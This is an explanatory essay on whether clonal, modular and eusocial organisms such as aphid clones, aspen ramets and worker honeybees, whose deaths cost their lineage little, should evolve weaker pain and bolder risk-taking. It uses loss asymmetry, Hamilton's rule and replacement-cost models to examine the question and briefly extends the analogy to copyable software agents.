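# Clonal, modular and eusocial organisms as analogues for copyable agents

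## The argument from costly injuries to expendable copies

Clonal, modular and eusocial organisms can lose a living part or member with little loss to their genetic lineage. A clonal organism multiplies by growing genetically identical copies of itself. A modular organism builds its body from repeated parts, such as a tree's shoots. Eusocial animals, such as ants, honeybees and naked mole-rats, live in colonies where generations overlap and members share the care of the young. Most members are workers, which rarely or never reproduce.

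An expendable unit is a part, copy or member, such as a leaf or a worker ant, whose death harms its lineage much less than the lineage's own death would. A lineage is a line of descent whose survival and multiplication natural selection acts on, such as a whole clone or the breeding line of an ant colony.

Whether such units feel pain, and how much, is speculative. If pain evolved because injuries harm an animal's lineage, an animal whose injuries do its lineage little harm might feel less pain, take more risks and die more readily defending the others. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, recalls hearing this argument several times about ants and bees. The same reasoning could apply to software agents, since one running copy of a program can end while the others continue.

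### Loss asymmetry

An animal that fails to find food or a mate today may lose almost nothing over its lifetime, but one that fails to avoid a predator may be killed and have no chance to make up the loss. Lima and Dill (1990) open their review of how animals weigh danger, *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation*, with this contrast. It is an example of loss asymmetry, which means that one injury can reduce an animal's future reproduction far more than one success can increase it.

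Suppose, for illustration, that a bird can expect to raise six more chicks in its life, and that one mating adds a one-in-twenty chance of raising a chick. The bird loses six expected chicks if it is fatally wounded and gains 0.05 from the mating, a ratio of 120 to 1. If a wound only lames the bird and cuts its remaining output by a tenth, the loss is still twelve times the gain from the mating.

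Carl Shulman used the asymmetry to explain why the worst pains are so much stronger than the best pleasures. According to Tomasik's account on Reducing Suffering, Shulman's explanation is that the worst single event for an organism destroys all its reproductive potential at once, while the best gives it some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a quick gain in status that may help it attract mates later. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compares the stakes per second. A few moments in a fire can kill or permanently injure. No meal or sex act has as much at stake per second, because starvation takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few expected offspring. Natural selection may therefore have favored making the pain of injury more motivating per second than any pleasure.

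Magnus Vinding gives the general form of this "evolutionary asymmetry" argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022). For evolved creatures, losses such as deadly injury typically reduce reproduction more than successes such as sex increase it, so suffering plausibly tends to feel stronger than pleasure. Because this asymmetry comes from evolutionary history, beings with a different history need not share it. Vinding presents the argument in order to answer it, in a dispute about whether happiness can morally outweigh suffering. The biological argument does not depend on how that moral question is answered.

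Vinding also considers an objection to the first step. A person who gains great power may have a huge number of children, so perhaps "winning big" raises reproduction above the average by more than dying lowers it. Vinding is not wholly convinced, and the reason seems right. Those children come from many separate matings over years, while a single death prevents all of them, so the loss from one death is still larger than the gain from one mating.

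### The five premises

Shulman compared good and bad events in the life of one animal. The argument about expendable units extends this comparison to different kinds of animal, and then to software.

1. An injury usually costs a solitary animal more reproduction than a single success brings.
2. The strength of bad feelings evolved to track that cost.
3. For an expendable unit, the cost of injury to the lineage is small.
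4. Expendable units should therefore feel less pain and take more risks.
5. Copyable agents resemble expendable units. (A copyable agent is a software agent whose state a person or program can duplicate, so that one running instance can end while others continue.)

The fourth step already appears in the scientific literature. Biologists sometimes describe an ant colony as a superorganism, in which the ants function like the cells of one body. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) write in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* that eusocial insects "might be expected to show reduced pain-like responses", given this view and because workers readily sacrifice themselves in defence.

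The prediction about risk follows from arithmetic alone. An animal should accept a gamble when the gain in offspring exceeds the chance of death multiplied by the offspring lost if it dies. The death of the bird above would mean six fewer chicks for its lineage, so it should accept a mating worth 0.05 chicks only if the chance of dying is below 1 in 120. If its death meant only 0.06 fewer chicks, it should accept the same mating at any risk below 5 in 6.

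That calculation holds the gain fixed while the loss shrinks, but the two can shrink together. Suppose a worker ant has a hundred foraging trips ahead of it, each equally useful to the colony. One trip is worth a hundredth of what the ant has left to contribute, so the ant should accept at most a 1% chance of death per trip, however small a share of the colony it is. It should accept a higher risk only if the colony can replace it easily. The prediction of greater boldness therefore depends on how much the colony loses when a unit dies compared with what it stands to gain, and colony size alone doesn't determine that.

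The prediction about pain depends on premise 2 as well, and on some way of telling how much pain an animal feels.

### Nociception, sensitization and pain

Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli by sensory nerves, together with the responses this triggers, whether or not the animal feels anything. For example, a person may jerk their hand back from a hot stove before they notice the heat.

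Pain is the unpleasant experience that may accompany nociception. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain how the association chose this wording in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*. The definition's notes add that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and that an animal's inability to communicate does not rule it out. During the revision, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues objected that the older definition confused what pain is with how to tell that someone is in pain. Much of the difficulty with ants and mole-rats lies in telling whether they are in pain.

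Sensitization is a lasting increase in responsiveness after injury. It is called allodynia when harmless stimuli begin to provoke the response, as when a shirt hurts a sunburnt shoulder, and hyperalgesia when harmful stimuli provoke a stronger response than before. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* assumes that pain mechanisms evolved from these older mechanisms, which detected damage and motivated animals to limit it. If so, an animal could have nociception and sensitization without pain.

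In experiments that Vorjans and colleagues describe, fruit flies that had lost a leg began to flee from a temperature of 38 °C that had not bothered them before, and they still did so 21 days after the injury. The injury had killed inhibitory neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which left the escape circuit less inhibited. Headless flies with an intact nerve cord could not complete the escape, so the response was more than a local reflex. These findings concern circuits and movement, however, and a fly that felt nothing might respond in the same way.

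Mammals present the same problem. Williams (2023), in *Pain*, points out that behaviour associated with pain can also indicate fear or sickness, and that no biomarker distinguishes them. Critics of rodent research have argued that a mouse withdrawing its paw from a stiff hair shows only a hypersensitive reflex. A lack of pain behaviour is no more reliable as evidence, because the nervous system can reduce pain when an animal has to fight or run. Behavioural evidence can make pain more or less probable without establishing it. Researchers can therefore observe the risk-taking in premise 4 directly but can only infer the reduced pain.

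### Evidence for and against each premise

Records of wounded wild animals bear most directly on the claim that an injury harms an animal more than a success benefits it. *Reduced injury risk links sociality to survival in a group-living primate* found that injured animals were substantially more likely to die than uninjured ones. Wounds that don't shorten an animal's life can still reduce its reproduction. *Snaring and wildlife wastage in Africa* summarises a study of female hyenas in the Serengeti, in which those with snare wounds lived about as long as other females but first bred later, had smaller litters and lost more of their offspring. *Latitudinal and temporal variation in injury and its impacts* found that Asian shore crabs that had lost limbs grew and reproduced less even though they ate more.

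Still, the evidence is limited. *Effects of physical impairments on fitness correlates of the white-footed mouse* notes that few studies compare impaired and unimpaired animals in the wild, and that experiments on limb loss in arthropods have given conflicting results on survival and reproduction. If maimed animals in some population bred as well as intact ones, that would count against premise 1 for that kind of injury. The premise would still hold for fatal wounds, where it is true almost by definition.

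Premise 2 is harder to test. Part of it is the modest claim that responding to damage does an animal more good than harm. An experiment on squid that Williams recounts supports this claim well. Researchers cut off part of one arm from each of a group of squid, some under anaesthetic and some without, and then exposed them to predatory fish. The fish preferred injured squid. Squid injured without anaesthetic, which had become sensitized, were more vigilant, began their defences earlier and survived better than those injured under anaesthetic. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* collects results from caterpillars, fruit flies and mice that also support the claim.

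These experiments compare sensitized animals with unsensitized ones. Premise 2 also implies that animals respond more strongly to an injury when they lose more from it. Testing this would require comparing responses to more and less harmful injuries, or responses to the same wound in species that lose much from it and species that lose little. Strong, lasting reactions to trivial injuries or indifference to ruinous ones would count against the premise.

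There is a theoretical reason to expect imperfect tracking. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, proposed what they called the life–dinner principle: prey run for their lives and predators only for their dinner, so selection should act more strongly on prey. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, checked the inference with a mathematical model. They write the strength of selection on prey to escape as

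$$S_x = \frac{aN_y}{\mu_x N_x + apN_y}$$

where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of prey and predators, $a$ is the rate at which each predator attacks, $p$ is the share of attacks that kill, and $\mu_x$ is the rate at which prey die of other causes. Set $a$ and $\mu_x$ to 1 and let half of all attacks succeed. With equal numbers of prey and predators, selection has a strength of 0.67. With ten prey to each predator it falls to about 0.10, although each attack is exactly as deadly as before, because any one animal now faces an attack far less often.

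The model describes escape, not feeling. But if selection set the strength of pain, pain should likewise increase with how much an injury reduces fitness, weighted by how often the injury happens. *Feeding ecology and behavioral adaptations shape injury patterns in central European ants* describes the frequency of injury in nature as poorly understood.

An animal dies only once, as Tomasik observes on Reducing Suffering, so it could learn nothing from a punishment signal at the moment of death. Dying hurts because tissue damage hurts, either through built-in triggers or through what the animal has learned from smaller injuries. The animal's feelings therefore track death, the largest loss it can suffer, only indirectly.

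It is also uncertain what kind of feeling does the tracking. Vinding suggests in the Center for Reducing Suffering essay that cravings of different strengths might drive animals both away from injury and towards mates, without any positive pleasure. Pleasure alone would probably not be enough. Tomasik, in another essay on Reducing Suffering, quotes Len Schubert's example of a robot built to enjoy nursing an injured leg, which would go looking for injuries. Knutsson (2017) makes the more basic objection to a 2012 blog post by Shulman, which compares amounts of pleasure and pain, that nobody has said what a unit of either is. The objection applies equally to a claim that an ant feels "less" pain than a solitary wasp, unless "less" means something observable, such as a weaker or shorter sensitization.

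Premise 3 is the easiest to test. An experimenter can remove workers from some colonies, or shoots from some plants, and count the offspring each colony or plant then produces. Little change in that number would support the premise. A drop nearly proportional to the share of workers or shoots removed would count against it, and so would large losses from having to replace them, including missed work and lost learning.

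The best comparisons for premise 4 are between close relatives, either eusocial and solitary species or sterile workers and breeders from the same colony. If the argument is right, the sterile animals should show weaker sensitization and bolder behaviour. Equally strong sensitization would be evidence against it, and Tomasik does expect non-reproducing ants and bees to feel significant pain.

Even clear evidence of boldness would not settle the prediction about pain. Risk-taking depends on how strongly gains attract an animal relative to how strongly losses repel it, so a bold animal may feel less pain, or it may feel more pleasure when it succeeds. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses the same ambiguity in short-lived animals, which also have little future to lose. Shulman thought weaker pain was the more likely explanation, arguing that simple animals can get by with fewer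 gradations of feeling. Others have instead inferred from the same observation that simple animals more easily reach the worst experience they can have.

Tomasik's evidence on short-lived animals is mixed. Brazilian fig wasps, which live one or two days as adults, fight to the death over figs to lay eggs in. Fruit flies are also short-lived, yet they learn to avoid an odour paired with an electric shock. The theory also predicts that animals grow more reckless as they age and have less to lose. Tomasik doubts that they do, and human recklessness seems to decline with age.

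The last premise extends the argument from organisms to copyable agents. In its support, Shulman and Bostrom note that a copy of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted digital mind, whereas producing a human baby takes nine months. Evidence for the resemblance would include signs that whole families of copies spread or disappear according to how their members behave, and that ending one instance loses little. Memories or skills that exist in only one instance would count against it. Easy copying alone does not make premise 2 apply to software, because that premise depends on a history of selection by injury. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could build minds with pleasures as intense as the worst torments, and in such minds the harm done by past injuries would not indicate the strength of pain.

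## Modules, clones and workers compared

A shoot on a rose bush, an aphid in a clone and a worker honeybee are all expendable, but they belong to their lineages in different ways. The shoot shares a body with the other shoots. The aphid lives separately and is genetically almost identical to its clone-mates. The honeybee also lives separately, but it shares far fewer genes with most of its nestmates and normally leaves no offspring.

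### Modules, ramets and workers

A module is a repeated part of one body that the body can lose and regrow, such as a shoot with its leaf and bud. *Plant individuality* (Clarke 2012) describes modules as self-reproducing and semi-autonomous. A shoot usually contains a meristem, a tissue whose cells keep dividing and can develop into any part of the plant. With enough water and nutrients, the shoot can survive and flower without the rest of the plant, so a gardener can grow a new rose from a cutting. Some animals also grow by repeating units, forming colonies of physically joined, animal-like members called zooids, such as coral polyps.

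The members of a clone can live apart. A strawberry plant sends out runners, which take root and grow into new plants. Each rooted plant is a ramet, a potentially independent member of the clone. Together the ramets form one genet, which is everything that has grown from a single fertilised egg, and they are still one genet after the runners rot away. The genet dies only when its last ramet dies.

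The ecologist John Harper made the distinction between genets and ramets central to the study of plant populations. Harper and White (1974), in *The Demography of Plants*, point out that births and deaths occur among both. In one ryegrass experiment they describe, some plots began with up to thirty times as many genets as others. After 20 weeks, all the plots had about the same density of shoots, which in a grass count as ramets. The plots still differed in how many genets had survived and how many shoots each genet had, so a count of dead shoots would not have shown how many genets had died.

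Harper and White also compare a spreading patch of duckweed, whose fronds break off as they form, to a single plant that falls to pieces while it grows. A frond that floats free is a ramet, but it would be a module with the same genes if it had stayed attached.

Eusocial workers pass on their genes indirectly by helping relatives reproduce, but they are usually not copies of one another. Each honeybee worker grows from its own fertilised egg, so a hive of 30,000 workers contains about 30,000 genets, whereas a strawberry patch may be a single genet.

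### Hamilton's rule

An animal that gives up its own offspring can still pass on its genes through the relatives it helps. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for such behaviour should spread. In its simplest form, his rule is

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and $r$ is their relatedness. Relatedness is the degree, above the population average, to which two individuals share genes. The average matters because any two honeybees share most of their genes simply by belonging to the same species. A bee that helped other bees at random would benefit those with and without the gene for helping alike, so $r$ would be zero.

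The relatedness, $r$, between clone-mates is 1. In ants and bees, males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so a father passes the same genes to all his daughters. Full sisters match on the half of their genes that came from him and, on average, on half of those that came from their mother, so their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Half-sisters with the same mother and different fathers have only the mother's part in common, so their relatedness is 0.25.

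Suppose a female gives up 10 offspring to save another female's life. A gene for doing so can spread if she saves a clone-mate who goes on to have more than 10 offspring. A full sister would need more than 13.3, and a half-sister more than 40.

Workers usually rear their mother's offspring instead of helping their sisters to breed. For such cases, *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) gives the rule as $r_b b > r_c c$, where $b$ can be the number of siblings a worker rears, $c$ the number of offspring she gives up, and $r_b$ and $r_c$ her relatedness to each. She is related to her full sisters by 0.75 and to her own offspring by 0.5, so rearing two full sisters passes on as many of her genes as rearing three offspring. But she is related to her brothers by only 0.25, so her relatedness to an equal mix of sisters and brothers averages 0.5, the same as to her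 own offspring.

The close relatedness of sisters does not fully explain why so many ants and bees are eusocial. Strassmann and Queller suggest that helping also works as life insurance. If a solitary wasp dies while foraging, her helpless young die too, but if she shares a nest with a relative, the survivor can finish raising them.

The value of $r$ also depends on who receives the help. If half the aphids on a stem came from an unrelated clone and a defender could not tell them from her own clonemates, her average relatedness to the aphids she protected would be about 0.5.

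### Sterility and relatedness

Relatedness enters Hamilton's rule as $r$, whereas sterility lowers $c$. Either can make self-sacrifice more worthwhile when the other stays the same.

Some aphid clones include soldiers that attack predators. In certain species a soldier that survives can grow up and reproduce, so she may give up many offspring by dying. Natural selection can still favor this sacrifice because the aphids she saves carry the same genes.

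Most honeybee workers in a colony are half-sisters rather than clones, because the queen mates with many males. When a worker dies, $c$, the number of offspring she gives up, is close to zero, mainly because she would probably have had none anyway. A relatedness of 0.25 is then enough for selection to favour her sacrifice, provided that her death helps the colony more than the rest of her working life would have done. If her nestmates were unrelated to her, $r$ would be zero, and selection would not favour the sacrifice however much it helped them, even if she were sterile.

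Low relatedness among honeybee workers helps to keep them from breeding. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5, to the queen's sons by 0.25 and to a half-sister's sons by only 0.125. She does best by laying her own eggs, but she also benefits when the queen's sons replace those of other workers. Workers accordingly destroy one another's eggs, which biologists call policing. If the queen had mated only once, the workers would be full sisters, and each would be related to her sisters' sons by 0.375 and so would favour them over the queen's sons.

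Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, distinguish between sterility caused by a worker's own genes and sterility imposed by other workers or the queen. Their mathematical model supports the prediction that when a queen mates only once, the higher relatedness among her offspring favours voluntary sterility if that sterility benefits the rest of the colony. They also note that single mating inhibits policing by workers and should have no effect on sterility imposed by the queen. A worker's sterility is therefore poor evidence that she is closely related to her nestmates.

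Strassmann and Queller describe a comparison of wasp and bee colonies in which some workers began laying eggs after the colony lost its queen. At least 60% of the workers in every colony kept helping. This share was larger in species whose workers were more closely related, and relatedness explained 62% of the variation. This is good evidence that relatedness promotes helping, although the workers who helped were giving up eggs rather than their lives.

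A Malaysian wasp, *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, provides evidence about the other cause. Females queue to replace the dominant breeder, and a female that reaches second place works less hard. Strassmann and Queller think she takes fewer risks for her relatives because her own chance to breed is near. If they are right, a change in $c$ can alter an animal's behaviour within its lifetime.

### One individual or many

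The ecologist Dan Janzen argued in 1977 that a clone of aphids or dandelions is a single "evolutionary individual". Female aphids can produce daughters without mating, and many dandelions set seed without sex. Janzen counted these offspring as growth rather than reproduction. On this view, a dandelion clone is like a huge tree with no trunk and its parts scattered over many fields, and when a ladybird eats an aphid, the clone loses a part, as a tree loses a leaf to a caterpillar.

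Loxdale (2008), in *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a ‘super-organism’*, points out that the super-organism view assumes clone-mates are genetically identical. However, DNA copying is imperfect, and *Rapid changes in clonal lines* (2003) suggests that every member of a clone might differ from the rest if researchers examined enough of the genome. A few harmless mutations would barely change relatedness ($r$). A mutation that makes one part of the clone multiply at the expense of the others matters more, because the parts no longer share the same evolutionary interests at that gene.

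Plants are more open to competition among their parts than most animals are, because a mutation in a shoot can pass into its seeds. A dog's puppies ordinarily do not inherit a mutation in its skin. Still, Clarke reports little direct evidence of selection among the parts of a single plant.

Other botanists reject Janzen's claim that a new clone-mate is only growth. Clarke gives the example of *Hydrilla verticillata*, a water weed whose plants in Florida are all female and cannot produce seeds. It spreads through tubers and buds and chokes waterways across the state, yet its fitness is zero if only new genets count as offspring. Botanists who count ramets would give it a high fitness. The argument about expendable units holds under either count, because the death of one plant among thousands of copies removes little of the clone.

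In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed that the defining trait of an organism is near-unanimous cooperation among its parts. They argued that an organism need not be physically connected or genetically uniform. In *Problems of multi-species organisms* (2016), they restated the definition as high cooperation with very low conflict. They call cooperation among relatives "fraternal", and apply the term to both the cells of a body and the members of an insect colony.

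Queller and Strassmann's test and Janzen's can give opposite answers. Aphid clone-mates have almost no genetic reason to compete, and *The social organism*, an essay on the philosophy site The Brains Blog, quotes Hamilton's prediction that clones should show "the highest degree of mutual altruism". But aphids scattered over a field have few opportunities to help each other, so their clone, though one individual by Janzen's standard, is a poor candidate for an organism by Queller and Strassmann's. A honeybee colony fails Janzen's test because it contains thousands of genotypes, but it does well on Queller and Strassmann's because its workers feed the young, cool the nest and adjust their foraging to the colony's needs.

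Cooperation in insect colonies has limits. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, larvae can apparently determine whether they become queens, and 5 to 20% of females do. Strassmann and Queller note that the colony needs far fewer and that workers kill the surplus. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, traces this kind of conflict to family structure, since members of a family, unlike the cells of a young clone, do not have identical genetic interests. *Contextual organismality* objects to placing a group at one fixed point on a scale of cooperation and conflict. The objection has some force, since a colony that loses its queen can change from almost complete cooperation to competition over egg-laying.

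### Pando, siphonophores and skin cells

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has used Pando, a clone of quaking aspen in Utah, as an analogy for AI systems. According to *Post-glacial biogeography of trembling aspen inferred from habitat models and genetic variance*, Pando covers 43 hectares and has 47,000 stems, with an estimated mass of 6,000 tonnes. New stems grow from the spreading roots. Each stem is a ramet, since it could live independently, and each consists of many modules. While the roots connect the stems, each stem is also a replaceable part of one body.

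The clone appears to be far older than its stems. Utah State University's *Sizing Up Pando* puts the older living stems at 120 to 150 years and says that no good method exists for dating the clone. *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando* later estimated the clone's age at 12,000 to 37,000 years by counting mutations. Two reviewers doubted that the data could support this estimate, noting that the sequencing was too shallow to detect the mutations reliably. One also objected to using a mutation rate from another tree species.

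A clone that keeps replacing its stems may also deteriorate with age. *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* (Ally, Ritland and Otto, 2010) reports that male fertility declines as aspen clones get older. Such a clone can keep spreading while becoming worse at founding new genets.

A siphonophore, such as the Portuguese man o' war, is a colony of zooids that looks like a single jellyfish. The zooids bud from one fertilised egg and stay joined. Some catch and digest food, and others swim or reproduce. A feeding zooid corresponds anatomically to a whole polyp, but it depends on the rest of the colony and usually cannot found a new colony. It is therefore less autonomous than a rose shoot, although it looks more like a complete animal. An article on the evolution of cooperation lists siphonophores alongside ant and bee colonies (Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, 2019).

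A skin cell is sterile and almost genetically identical to the cells it serves. Bourke classes such cells with workers as altruists, because both give up reproduction to help others reproduce. A skin cell is not a module in Clarke's sense, since it cannot grow into a new body. But some ordinary body cells have given rise to lineages of their own, as transmissible cancers. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives examples from dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, in which tumour cells pass between animals and evolve by natural selection.

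| Unit | Relatedness to similar units | Own reproduction | Nervous system | Ease of replacement | Does learned information die with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose shoot (module) | About 1 within the plant | Can flower and set seed | None | Easy while other buds survive | No clear evidence of learning |
| Pando stem (ramet) | About 1 | Can flower and add to the roots that produce new stems | None | A sprout is quick, a large tree takes decades | No clear evidence of learning |
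| Siphonophore zooid | About 1 | Only in reproductive zooids | Nerves connected with the colony's | The colony can bud more | Unclear |
| Aphid in a clone | About 1 | Usually, though some soldiers are sterile | Its own brain | Easy in good conditions, since daughters mature in a week or two | Yes, whatever it has learned |
| Honeybee worker | 0.25 to most workers, 0.75 to full sisters | Rare, and only sons | Its own brain | About three weeks from egg to adult, with a queen and nurses | Partly |
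| Skin cell | About 1 | None outside the body | None of its own | Easy, by division of other cells | No |

The "partly" for the honeybee refers to the waggle dance, which a returning forager uses to show where she found food. Strassmann and Queller describe how foragers dance more for better sources and so recruit more followers. Other bees can therefore keep visiting a good patch of flowers after the bee that found it dies, but they don't inherit the skill she gained by handling those flowers.

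The nervous system matters most for the prediction about pain. When a burn kills skin cells, nerves carry signals to a brain that serves the whole body, so the person may be in severe pain even though each cell is expendable. A hive has no shared brain, so each bee must detect and respond to its own injuries. If bees feel pain, natural selection could in principle weaken it in workers, whereas a skin cell has no pain of its own to weaken. Comparing workers to body cells may explain why workers readily die, but it gives little reason to think that they feel as little as cells do.

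## What a lost part or worker costs its lineage

A sterile worker has no offspring of its own to lose, but its death still harms the colony. The size of that harm determines how much danger the worker should accept. The calculation is simplest for a solitary animal.

A solitary animal's residual reproductive value is the number of offspring it can still expect to have. Cooper and Blumstein (2015), in *Escape behavior*, point out that this value drops to zero when a predator kills the animal. Call the value $R$. If the animal can gain $b$ offspring by feeding in the open, where it has a probability $p$ of dying, the rule that applied to the bird and its mating becomes

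$$pR < b$$

If $R$ is 100 and $b$ is 1, the animal should feed in the open only when its chance of dying is below 1%. This rule counts the gain even if the animal dies. But a forager that dies on the way home delivers nothing, so its limit is slightly lower, at $b/(R+b)$, or 0.99% in this case.

The more an animal has to lose, the more careful it should be. The mathematician Colin Clark named this the asset-protection principle in 1994. A fish that has grown enough to double its $R$ from 100 to 200 should accept only half the risk for the same meal. *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt 2002) gives a second prediction from Clark's model, that animals should generally accept more danger late in the feeding season. The two predictions can conflict, since a fish late in the season has usually grown. Reinhardt modeled young salmon whose growth depends on temperature and body size,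 and found that the added realism changed the results. The principle therefore predicts the effect of a larger $R$, other things being equal, better than it predicts how an animal's caution will change over a season.

### Replacement cost

A colony that loses a worker can often rear another. For a replaceable worker, the loss in the rule is then the replacement cost, $L$, instead of $R$:

$$L = c + g + k$$

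Here $c$ is what the colony gives up to rear a successor, $g$ is the value of the work missed until the successor takes over, and $k$ is the value of what the dead worker had learned. All three are in the same unit as $b$, the number of offspring the colony eventually produces. The worker should take the risk if $pL < b$.

If $c$ is 6, $g$ is 3 and $k$ is 1, then $L$ is 10. For a gain of 1, the worker should accept up to a 10% chance of dying, compared with 1% for the solitary animal, but it should still refuse a 20% chance.

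Reducing the resources needed to rear a worker has a limited effect. If $c$ fell to zero, $L$ would still be 4 and the limit would rise only to 25%, because the colony would still have to wait for the new worker to grow up and learn the job. If $g$ were also zero, $L$ would be 1, and the worker could accept almost any risk of death for a gain of 1, but no risk above 10% for a gain of 0.1. A worker should accept certain death only if the colony gains more than $L$, as may happen when a defender saves many nestmates.

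The formula needs adjusting for old workers. If a worker would have died tomorrow, the colony loses one day's work, since it would have had to rear her successor anyway. If she had a quarter of her working life left, the colony loses roughly a quarter of $c$, because her death only brings the next rearing forward. Colonies therefore lose less by keeping young workers in the nest and sending old ones outside. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 10* describes ageing ant foragers as "expendable probes" that a colony spreads over the surrounding ground.

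The same terms apply to a plant that loses a shoot. It has to grow new tissue ($c$) and gets less sugar from photosynthesis in the meantime ($g$), while $k$ is probably zero. AntWiki compares ant colonies to plants because both stay in one place and have no fixed adult size. A beetle would die if it lost half its body, but a colony under stress can shrink to the size and mix of workers typical of a younger colony and then grow again, much as a shrub does after pruning.

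### Worker deaths in the colony's energy budget

George Oster and Edward Wilson developed an energy-based theory of foraging in social insects in 1978. By AntWiki's account, they treated a worker's death as the loss of "a packet of energy" that the colony had invested in an egg, a larva and a pupa, after which the colony carries on. Their method converts everything the colony does into calories. Food brought home is a gain, deaths are a loss, and nest defence counts as a gain of the calories it saves by preventing deaths.

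Energy is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for reproduction while a colony is growing. Many ant colonies first put their resources into more workers and later switch to rearing new queens and males, so a colony that accumulates more worker tissue can usually produce more reproductive offspring. How many it produces also depends on its mix of workers, its stored food and the condition of its nest.

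A colony has already spent the energy that went into a worker by the time she dies, so its loss is either the energy it will spend on a successor or the work that nobody will do. Kramer and Schaible (2013), in *Life Span Evolution in Eusocial Workers*, count both the resources a colony has invested in a dead worker and the future work it loses. Adding the two in full would count one loss twice, because the colony invested the resources to get the work. The formula for $L$ avoids this by including missed work only until the successor takes over.

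The cost of deaths also affects how hard a worker should work. In 1988 Alasdair Houston, Paul Schmid-Hempel and Alex Kacelnik showed that when harder work makes a forager more likely to die, the pace that brings in the most food is no longer the pace at which the colony grows fastest. A simple version of the argument writes the colony's daily growth rate as

$$\text{growth} = \frac{e}{c} - m$$

where $e$ is the food each worker brings home per day, $c$ is the food needed to rear a worker, and $m$ is the share of workers that die each day. Suppose that steady workers bring home 1 load a day and 2% of them die, while hurried workers bring home 1.2 loads and 4% die. If a new worker costs 20 loads, the steady colony grows by 3% a day and the hurried one by 2%. If a new worker costs only 5 loads, the steady colony grows by 18% and the hurried one by 20%. Cheap replacement makes the more dangerous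 pace worthwhile.

Schmid-Hempel, Winston and Ydenberg (1993) conclude in *Foraging of individual workers in relation to colony state* that workers should adjust their effort to the condition of the colony rather than always work as hard as they can. A worker matters more early in the season, because the food she collects helps raise workers who collect more food. In a colony growing by 2% a day, losing one worker leaves the colony about seven workers smaller 100 days later. A founding queen who forages for herself is in the position of a solitary animal, because her death ends the colony.

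Clark and Dukas (1994), in *Balancing Foraging and Antipredator Demands*, measured a bee's success by the total energy she delivers before she dies. If she dies on any given trip with probability $M$ and each completed trip yields energy $E$, her expected lifetime delivery is

$$F = \frac{1-M}{M}\,E$$

The fraction is the number of trips she can expect to complete. With a 1% risk of dying on each trip, she completes 99 trips on average, and if each yields 1 unit she delivers 99 units. A richer patch of flowers that yields 1.5 units per trip at a 2% risk gives her only 49 trips and 73.5 units. By this measure she should choose the poorer, safer patch, even though she is sterile.

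The replacement-cost rule can give the opposite answer. The richer patch offers an extra half unit per trip for an extra 1% chance of death, which is worthwhile if $L$ is below about 50 units. A colony that can replace a bee for 10 units should therefore send her to the dangerous flowers. The answers differ because lifetime delivery doesn't count what the bee's successor would bring in. The replacement-cost rule suits a colony that can rear a new worker in response to each death, while lifetime delivery suits one with a fixed supply of workers that cannot rear another any sooner when one dies.

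A solitary bee should be warier than a worker under either rule, because her death also ends her reproduction. A social forager can therefore use good feeding places that are too dangerous for a solitary one, which Clark and Dukas called "an advantage of sociality" in their paper's title. Showing that real workers are bolder would require evidence from foraging insects.

### Cheap and expensive workers

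The amount of resources a colony needs to replace a worker can evolve. A colony that puts a lot of resources into a durable worker wastes much of them if a predator eats her in her first week outside. Kramer and Schaible studied this with a mathematical model of a colony that lasts for one 200-day season. Its workers gather food, use part of it to maintain their own bodies and give the rest to the colony, which rears more workers at first and new queens after a switching date. For each of 100 levels of outside danger, a computer searched for the amount of upkeep and the switching date that left the most queens alive at the end of the season.

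The best level of upkeep fell as danger rose. A worker's life expectancy at the start of the season fell from about 74 days at the lowest danger to about 11 at the highest. Most of this drop came directly from the danger, and reduced upkeep accounted for at most about five days. Even so, colonies that adjusted both upkeep and switching date produced considerably more queens than colonies that kept the settings suited to a safe environment. The fall in upkeep depends on how strongly crowding reduces each forager's returns. When Kramer and Schaible made this effect very strong, the pattern reversed, and the best strategy was to put less into workers in safe environments.

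They also compare two related ants. *Lasius niger* forages in the open, and its workers live for one or two years. *Lasius flavus* lives mostly underground, and its workers are about 50% heavier and may live for up to ten years. These differences fit the model, but the species also differ in many other ways, including diet.

Within a fire ant colony, a large worker takes at least four times as many resources to maintain as a small one. Large workers forage only during the last quarter of their lives, whereas small and medium-sized workers forage for about the last half. Large workers therefore face the dangers of foraging later in life, as predicted by the argument that colonies should delay risk for workers that take more resources to replace.

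A skilled worker can be a serious loss even if it took few resources to rear. Kramer and Schaible describe insect workers as easy to replace if they take few resources to produce and do not become more valuable with experience. They add that if the members of a group became more efficient by staying together, replacing one could make the whole group less efficient. In the formula, such a group has a large $k$. Honeybees do become more skilled at handling flowers, so assuming that workers don't learn is safer for some jobs and species than for others.

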